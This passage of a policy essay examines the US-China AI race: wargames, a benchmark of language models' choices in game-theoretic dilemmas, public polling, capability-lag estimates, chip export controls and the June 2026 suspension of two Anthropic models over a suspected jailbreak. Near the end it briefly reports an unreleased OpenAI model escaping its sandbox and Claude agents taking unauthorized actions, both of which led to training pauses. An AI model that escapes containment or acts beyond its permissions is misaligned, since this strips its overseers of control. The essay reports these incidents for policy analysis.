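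*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* recounts that many players, some of them former senior national-security officials, wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it. Others raised the idea of stealing the model. Their willingness to escalate gives some support to the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, because a threat works only if the rival believes it. But they would have been risking war without knowing how capable the Chinese system was, how far comparable American models had progressed or even who had attacked them.

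RAND has since designed a game called Breakwater around this danger. Players compete in a race to AGI and may use cyberattacks, military force or other means to slow a rival, while researchers watch how the players' beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks they take. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) rightly presents the early results as initial observations and hypotheses.

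Nobody played China in Two Moonshots or Cyber Surprise. China's actions were scripted, and the Two Moonshots script had it sprinting for AGI, which Rendall and colleagues doubt is happening. The games are therefore evidence of how Americans with some experience of government might react to a Chinese sprint, but not evidence that China would start one or refuse an American offer to slow down. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", and it would be a mistake to treat the number of aggressive recommendations as a probability of war.

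In both scenarios, players wanted a way to find out quickly what the most advanced systems could do, at home and abroad, a conclusion that doesn't depend on guessing China's intentions. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which draws on 26 games, likewise collects the capabilities and plans that players thought they would need before a crisis. A government that relies on a company's own claim to have reached AGI is in a poor position either to negotiate or to decide whether to race.

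### How language models choose

Language models can play thousands of these dilemmas cheaply. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios drawn from a public catalogue of AI risks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 matched the risks to six standard games, wrote the scenarios and rejected the weak ones. As a check, two people sorted 30 of the scenarios by game and agreed on 26.

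In one scenario, the model advises the defence minister of a medium-sized country whose laboratories already fly drones that can kill without human confirmation. The minister can agree to verifiable limits or deploy the drones quickly, and a rival faces the same choice at the same time. If both agree to limits, they stay roughly equal and avoid a dangerous arms race, but either would gain most by deploying quickly while the other accepted limits. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to deploy quickly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits.

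Cobben and colleagues counted how often each model picked the action that was best for both sides combined. The results for six of the models show how much they differ.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 46% |
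| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 35% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 61% |

The paper's headline figure, that models fail in 39 per cent of cases, is what remains after the 61 per cent average. But "failure" means different things in different games. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma goes against self-interest, so Claude's 98 per cent cooperation rate shows concern for both sides, and a minister might reasonably call it bad advice. A model that refuses to cooperate in a stag hunt gives up the best result for its own side out of caution or distrust, as GPT-5.2 did in more than two-thirds of those games.

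Gemini 3 Flash behaved most like the self-interested state in the formal models. It usually cheated where cheating gave it an advantage and usually cooperated where cooperation could be stable. The choices of a model like this depend heavily on whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Cobben and colleagues treat capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, which the game theorists dispute.

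Changing the games to encourage cooperation improved outcomes by up to 31 per cent, and mediation worked best. This is only slightly encouraging for a treaty with a neutral mediating body, because the players were language models, which have no voters, no generals and nothing to lose.

For the same reason, the test is evidence about how models advise, but hardly any evidence about how governments will act. The scenarios also extend far beyond races between states to matters such as election manipulation and medical malpractice. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in the table, so the scores are dated. The spread between the scores is a more lasting worry. If officials come to rely on AI for advice in a crisis, two governments could get opposite recommendations about the same treaty because they bought different software.

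### What Americans tell pollsters

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said "too quickly", compared with 54 per cent of Republicans.

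The poll came just after a run of alarming news about AI, but Americans had given similar answers before. In February, months before the intrusion into Hugging Face, 63 per cent told Pew that AI was advancing "too quickly", while 19 per cent said "at about the right pace", 2 per cent said "too slowly" and 16 per cent were "not sure" (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). A YouGov poll for The Economist in May put the share saying "too quickly" at 71 per cent (YouGov, 2026). In a similar YouGov poll a few weeks later, 66 per cent of Republicans said the same, so the gap between the parties may be smaller than AP-NORC found.

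A government has to decide whether to slow AI development when China may not, but a poll question about whether AI is moving too fast doesn't present people with that choice. AP-NORC came a little closer by asking how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 people rated human control as extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But people could rate both aims highly without having to choose between them.

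One respondent, Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, did address the trade-off. She told the Associated Press she didn't understand why America had to do something just because China was doing it. A pollster could find out how many people agree with her by asking one group whether the United States should slow AI development "even if China does not" and a second group whether it should do so "if China does too". A president would learn far more from the difference between the two groups' answers than from the 64 per cent figure.

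Another figure of 64 per cent comes from a 2025 poll on a different question. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that this share of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues cite the poll and say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported it. As they report it, the proposition included no mention of a rival or any disadvantage of waiting, and few people are likely to want superintelligence before anyone can control it. The result still makes it hard for a politician to claim that the public wants to build superintelligence as fast as possible.

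Roussel and colleagues count such polls among their evidence that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing, but the polls they list used different questions, so they don't establish a rise. In 2023, 43 per cent of respondents told YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, and about 60 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. No government ordered the pause, so public support in a poll doesn't necessarily predict policy.

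In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, which Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe on the scale of humanity permanently losing control. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent. These figures are estimates of how likely a disaster is. Whether one country should slow down alone also depends on how its rival would respond, which expertise in machine learning does little to predict.

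All of these public polls were of Americans, so they don't show how much room Xi has to compromise. They suggest that many American voters would support a president who agreed to a verified mutual slowdown. Neither party yet has a clear lead in public trust on AI. Labow reports that 23 per cent trust the Democrats more on the issue and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent trust neither to do a good job.

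That distrust could also become part of the contest between the two countries. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which China stirs up American anger over lost jobs and unsafe AI, then moves on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, found that the propaganda worked because its targets already distrusted the government and AI companies. RAND's recommendations include credible safety commitments from the companies. A government in a hurry might find it easier to dismiss its critics as victims of Chinese propaganda, even those who formed their views independently.

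## How close the race is, and what it has done to rules

A president who wanted to slow American AI without letting China overtake it would need to know how far ahead American laboratories are. Recent estimates range from about three months to a year, depending on which models and tasks the testers choose. The two countries are much further apart in computing power and money.

### The lag in months

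Testers usually measure the gap as the time since an American or closed model first performed as well as a given Chinese or open-weight model. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 with its own set of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek has also published its own estimate, which the Council on Foreign Relations quotes.

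| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and the first closed model to match it | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimates the lag at four to seven months, though only for cyber tasks. It also worked with CAISI to test Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model did significantly worse than the newest frontier models.

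These figures differ partly because they compare different things. Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison is a reasonable guide to the national gap. But if Chinese laboratories keep their best models closed, as Anthropic says they have begun to do, the comparison will make China look further behind than it is. Unreleased American models make China look closer than it is, because comparisons of public models leave out those that companies use only internally.

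The measured lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Scores on that test rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, so seven months can separate a model that usually fails from one that usually succeeds. Developers can also tune a model to well-known public tests, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is on unfamiliar work.

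Even a precise lag can mislead. In June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that level. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. The lag measures how long Zhipu took to match GPT-5.4's score, and Zhipu might need much longer to reach 60.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) treats a fall in the performance gap from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months as proof that technological leads don't last. His figure comes from a Stanford report of April 2025 and measures a difference in scores, which can't be converted directly into months. The gap has not closed since. Epoch AI now puts the average lag of open-weight models at four months, up slightly from its earlier estimate of three. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the American lead may be growing because American companies now use AI to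 speed up their research.

### Chips and money

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans that projects Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese companies also get American chips through gaps in the export controls, so they have more computing power than Huawei's output suggests. Another study cited in the paper estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened those controls.

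Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in how people read these numbers. But Chinese developers' complaints about a chip shortage support the same conclusion.

The difference in spending is just as large. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion across its funding rounds and stock market listing, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its own listing in November. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, still far less than the American companies spend.

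Anthropic says laboratories with so little computing power stay within months of the frontier because of their talent, gaps in the export controls and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. But a country with few chips might train one excellent model and still be unable to run millions of copies of it for companies, researchers and the armed forces. The lag between the best models therefore understates the American advantage in any contest that depends on using AI at scale.

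### Why a few months matter

A lead of a few months matters more to national security for a model that can break into computers than for most technologies, because defenders can use those months to repair their systems. Anthropic says that after gaining access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

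A state that paused alone would also give up some or all of its lead. If American laboratories stopped for six months while Chinese ones continued at the same speed, an eight-month American lead would shrink to two months, and a four-month lead would become a two-month deficit.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a clear lead makes pausing alone much easier to justify. In their winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1, the harm from losing control must be about 8.9 to justify pausing alone for an equal rival, but only about 1.4 for a leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning.

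This supports Dario Amodei's claim to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, that a country with a two-year lead could spend six months of it on safety. But in the model the same lead makes the trailing country less willing to join a mutual pause, so a government that widens its lead can be more cautious itself but is less likely to get an agreement. Nobody has worked out how many months of real lead correspond to an 88 per cent chance of winning.

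Chinese laboratories might slow down if American ones did. *America First*, a Substack essay, calls it very plausible that slowing American AI would also slow open models elsewhere. If the developers of those models depend heavily on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, they would have to wait for new American models to copy. But the essay relies on one researcher's rough estimate of what drives these developers' progress.

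### What Washington and Beijing are aiming for

The first line of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, describes a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI, which does not necessarily mean building superintelligence. Transformer reports that officials under President Biden came to believe that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain lasting dominance, and so tried to keep advanced chips from China. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent general intelligence "a distraction". David Sacks, then in charge of White House AI policy, said the United States would win if the world ran on American technology. The plan accordingly favours exports, new data centres and fewer rules.

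In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) want a harder line on China and complain that the plan mentions the country only twice. Their complaint supports the view that the plan is mostly about economic competition. The administration has since adopted the word "superintelligence", but officials use it for advanced AI in general, so its adoption is weak evidence of a new goal.

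China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its main current strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to put AI to use across industry and never mentions general intelligence or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is cautious wording for a national priority. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led sprint would need.

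China's companies have more ambitious goals than these documents set out. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build general intelligence. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will produce it and think an AI needs to act in the physical world.

A government that wanted the strongest models but couldn't get the chips for them would probably also adopt this strategy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says a focus on adoption suits a country with strong industry, plenty of data and fewer advanced chips. Her explanation holds whether China prefers adoption or has settled for it. What Beijing would do if chips became plentiful depends on which is true, so its published plans are a poor guide to that.

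### Whether the race is a misreading

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the race as a self-fulfilling prophecy, driven by fear that the other side will reach general intelligence first. The essay warns that believing American companies were close to that point could lead Beijing to act against Taiwan, where factories make those companies' chips. It also quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

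There is some evidence that this talk affects China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the American plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety rules. This is one person's remark, but it describes a way that talk of a race could help to start one.

American companies have used the story of a race with China to sell things. In 2017, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for general intelligence and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up, according to reporting that Transformer cites. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. That false claim is a good reason to ask for evidence when a company invokes China, though it doesn't show that the rivalry in 2026 is imaginary.

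Anthropic has an interest too. The Decoder (2026) pointed out that it published *2028* on 14 May, during Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating export controls. Its argument is still worth taking seriously. Anthropic wants democracies to gain a lead of 12 to 24 months because it thinks that in a close race, companies would cut back on testing and governments would be afraid to regulate them. It also expects safety talks with China to go better from a strong position. In Armstrong's model of the race, too, a close contest is more dangerous when both sides know how close it is. But Anthropic does not explain why Beijing would accept limits that kept it in second place.

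Some of the disagreement is about facts. The Cairo Review essay describes China's leading AI developers as civilian companies with few or no links to the army. Anthropic replies, in effect, that the army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate drone swarms. Both can be right, because an army can use a model that a civilian company built for other customers.

Dodge and Hochberg go further and argue that China supports arms control on AI because it intends to cheat and because it is behind. They base the claim about cheating on China's record on trade agreements and on comparisons with the Soviet Union and with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles, none of which involved AI. Their second reason is more plausible, since any country that is behind gains when the leader stops. But it is the opposite of Sullivan's account, in which the Chinese saw American proposals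 for limits as a trap.

There is strong evidence that companies are competing, with two governments each backing their own country's companies. There is much less evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence, but the belief that it is may affect safety rules as much as an actual race would.

### Rules weakened in the name of the race

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that giving them up fails even as a security policy, because leads are short and the dangers the rules would have reduced remain. He is right that rivals soon match most abilities. His claim that good rules speed up innovation is weaker. Part of his evidence is a 15 per cent rise in funding for financial start-ups that tested products under a regulator's supervision, which is little guide to how a limit on training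 runs would affect innovation.

Politicians and companies that cite China when they oppose a rule may be sincere, or they may use the argument because it persuades people. The second is more likely if the rule would not have slowed frontier development at all.

California's SB 1047 would have applied to the training of the largest AI models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Because the bill covered training, the claim was at least relevant. But the firm invests in AI companies, so it had reason to oppose the bill whatever China did.

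The link between the race and deregulation was weaker in 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and a plan to withhold broadband money from states that regulated AI. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. But the moratorium would also have stopped rules on hiring software and medical chatbots, and such rules have almost no effect on training runs. Congress rejected the moratorium, and California passed SB 53 that September.

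In summer 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act to postpone its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Officials did this partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. European leaders also worried about competitiveness, and Vice-President Vance had criticised their approach in Paris. The delay covers uses such as CV screening, but the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force. It may help European companies adopt AI, but it does little to improve anyone's position in the race to build the most capable models.

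Anthropic's retreat had a more direct effect on frontier development. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions for its own models. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

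That competitor could be another American company. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's closest rivals are therefore American, and it would have had much the same commercial reason to drop the pledge even if China had no AI industry. Competition clearly weakened this rule, but competition between states was probably not the main cause.

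### Companies that slowed down anyway

Later in 2026, two companies slowed some of their work despite the same competition. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic then disclosed that, after three incidents involving its agents, it had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

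Both companies had endorsed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", and Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of it. The incidents are a simpler explanation, because the pauses followed them and largely covered the kind of work in which agents had misbehaved.

In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might seek a coordinated pause with rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement could be difficult. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models without such an agreement. According to A News, it has since cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards, so that careful developers don't lose ground to rivals. This is the prisoner's dilemma from a company's point of view, and again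 the rivals include American firms.

Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model is a better test of whether a company will slow down by choice, because no particular incident prompted it. Amodei announced that initial training would be delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January, and for longer if safety work had not progressed enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees moved to safety work.

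By Amodei's figures, six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of the American lead over China. It could be half of a three-month lead over another American company. But Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected much damage.

Some observers suspected a commercial motive even before the delay. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that in June Anthropic called on laboratories to slow down or pause, days after it had reportedly filed for its stock market listing. A reputation for caution can attract customers and staff. Amodei openly relies on this in what he calls a "race to the top", in which companies copy a rival's safety practices to compete with it. If he is right, competition can strengthen restraint.

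The delay is also small compared with the recent speedup in AI development. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, even with six weeks lost, a year would bring far more progress than the year before.

Rivalry with China seems to matter more for how far companies will go. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first, yet he wants the industry to slow down. He had written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. A lead of six to 12 months is too short to allow that delay if China keeps its pace. His plan therefore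 depends on coordination with China and on export controls to keep the United States ahead in the meantime.

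## Controls on chips and on access to models

Amodei's plan relies on export controls, the main capability-level controls any government has tried. They limit how much computing power a country's companies can get, almost regardless of what the companies want it for. For 18 days in June 2026, the American government also used export law to limit who could use two of Anthropic's models.

### Why advanced chips are a point of leverage

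Very few companies can make the chips that train AI models, whereas anyone can copy a model once it is published. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips but has no factories, so it relies on TSMC in Taiwan, the leading foundry (a company that manufactures chips for others). TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it.

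American law reaches the foreign companies in this chain through foreign direct product rules, under which a chip made abroad can need an American licence if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC's factories use many American machines, so the American government can restrict what TSMC sells to China. The Dutch government has also never let ASML ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. China's leading foundry, SMIC, makes advanced chips with older machines by exposing each layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips.

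### From the first rule to the diffusion rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. The controls, described in the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Controlling the equipment mattered as much as controlling the chips, because China could otherwise have bought the machines and made its own chips.

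The Bureau rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 15,800. The 2022 rule restricted chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more only if they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon sold China two chips, the A800 and H800, that had full processing power but slower links to other chips. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the condition about links, and both chips became restricted.

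| Nvidia chip | TPP | Links to other chips | Memory bandwidth | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s | Restricted in October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s | Restricted in October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | Restricted in October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | Restricted in April 2025, allowed again that July |
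| H200 | 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | Case by case since January 2026 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the 2023 limits. It has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power, so it is poor for training a large model from scratch. But it has more memory bandwidth than the H100, which largely determines how fast a chip can run a model, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each word the model writes. Newer training methods also have a model write huge numbers of trial answers, and the H20 is useful for that too.

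In December 2024 the Bureau added 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers and extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, according to *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024). China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment.

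A month later, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to control where advanced chips went worldwide. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the administration's diffusion rule to the Allies' rationing system in the First World War. Close allies had almost unrestricted access to chips, while China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo had none. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, faced national caps. A company in one of these countries that obtained a special security certification could import more than six times the amount otherwise allowed for the whole country.

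The diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP of training compute, which California later used too. This was the closest the United States has come to a standing control on frontier models themselves. But in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, objecting that the caps would hold back American companies and insult friendly countries.

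### The reversals over the H20 and H200

The Trump administration was less consistent about sales to China. It restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, reversed the decision in July, and in August agreed to allow sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged domestic companies from buying it. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share.

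In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security formally stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export such chips to China and began to review applications case by case. This policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. The H200 is well within both limits, although it has more than six times the processing power of the H20, which Washington had restricted nine months earlier.

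The January rule applied only to exports from the United States to China. The Bureau continued to presume that it would refuse licences for shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' operations abroad (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia. This looks backwards, though American officials can more easily inspect shipments that start in the United States.

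Supporters of selling H200 chips to China, such as David Sacks, want Chinese developers to stay dependent on American technology. Opponents say every chip sold there adds to a rival's computing power. The administration has acted on both views within a year, so it is unclear what the controls are meant to achieve.

### Chips rented in third countries

A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* quotes Dylan Patel of the chip research company SemiAnalysis, who said in January 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of several American cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in only a few years, much of it for Chinese companies.

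Renting out computing power was legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its rules didn't cover services in which the provider sent the customer no chip, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Guidance dated 31 May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) confirmed that exporters needed licences for chips going to Chinese-owned companies in any country. It left open the case where a Malaysian company owns the chips and a Chinese company uses them.

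The rule of 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later, addresses that case. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it is meant to make it harder for companies from China and other embargoed countries to use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI is the administration's new abbreviation for AI).

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives such a company access to more than 12 million TPP. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to linked ones that share work. The rule can also cover chips already installed. For example, if a data centre in Malaysia later takes on a large Chinese customer, its owner must apply for a licence.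 Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get one.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, released in December 2024, gives a training total of about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. At that rate, 760 chips could repeat the run in about five months. A current frontier model needs far more computing power to train, so the limit is low enough to obstruct a Chinese company that wants to train one abroad. It is much less of an obstacle to running finished models on several smaller, unlinked rentals.

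The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that chips will be passed on to China. American companies' own data centres there are exempt if they report. Another part makes it harder for designers in some countries to order advanced chips from a foundry without a licence. In 2024, researchers found a chip made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, apparently because another Chinese company had placed the order. The new test also affects designers in friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized".

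The Bureau will consider licence applications under the November rule case by case, so a later administration, or this one after a trade deal, could approve many of them. The rule may also exceed the Bureau's powers, and a data centre that loses its Chinese customers has good reason to sue. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau had supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

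### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied this rule to AI models. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against misuse in hacking. On 12 June the department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers rather than try to sort them by nationality.

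The government apparently feared that someone had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said that in the demonstration it saw, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in defending its model, and the government gave it only verbal evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether the danger justified the order.

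The Commerce Department let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Neither side described any technical change. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved.

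The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order to Anthropic the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order also affected internal deployment, which most AI laws barely cover. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, noted that it would keep many of the company's foreign employees from using the models. But American employees could keep using them, and the order did not prevent Anthropic from training a stronger model.

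The order was also a poor way to keep capability from China in particular, because it treated a British safety tester the same as a Chinese intelligence officer. Critics said the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). But the shutdown lasted eighteen days, which is short compared with a lag of several months, and American research continued in the meantime.

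Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets a clear and fair process for doing so. The United States has since moved further from such a law. The November rule deleted the diffusion rule's control on model weights, so the government now has no standing rule on exporting them. The government can still send another letter like the one in June, if the courts agree that export law allows such letters.

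### Copying a model through its answers

A company can use distillation to learn from a rival's model without obtaining its weights. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

These are accusations by competitors, and nobody outside the companies can check the account records. If the numbers are right, they are large enough to matter. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it used about 800,000 answers from R1 and V3 to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, which became much better at mathematics and programming. But distillation requires a student model that is already capable, and the student learns mainly what its teacher can do, so distillation is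 better for catching up than for overtaking. The developer also still needs chips to run the resulting model.

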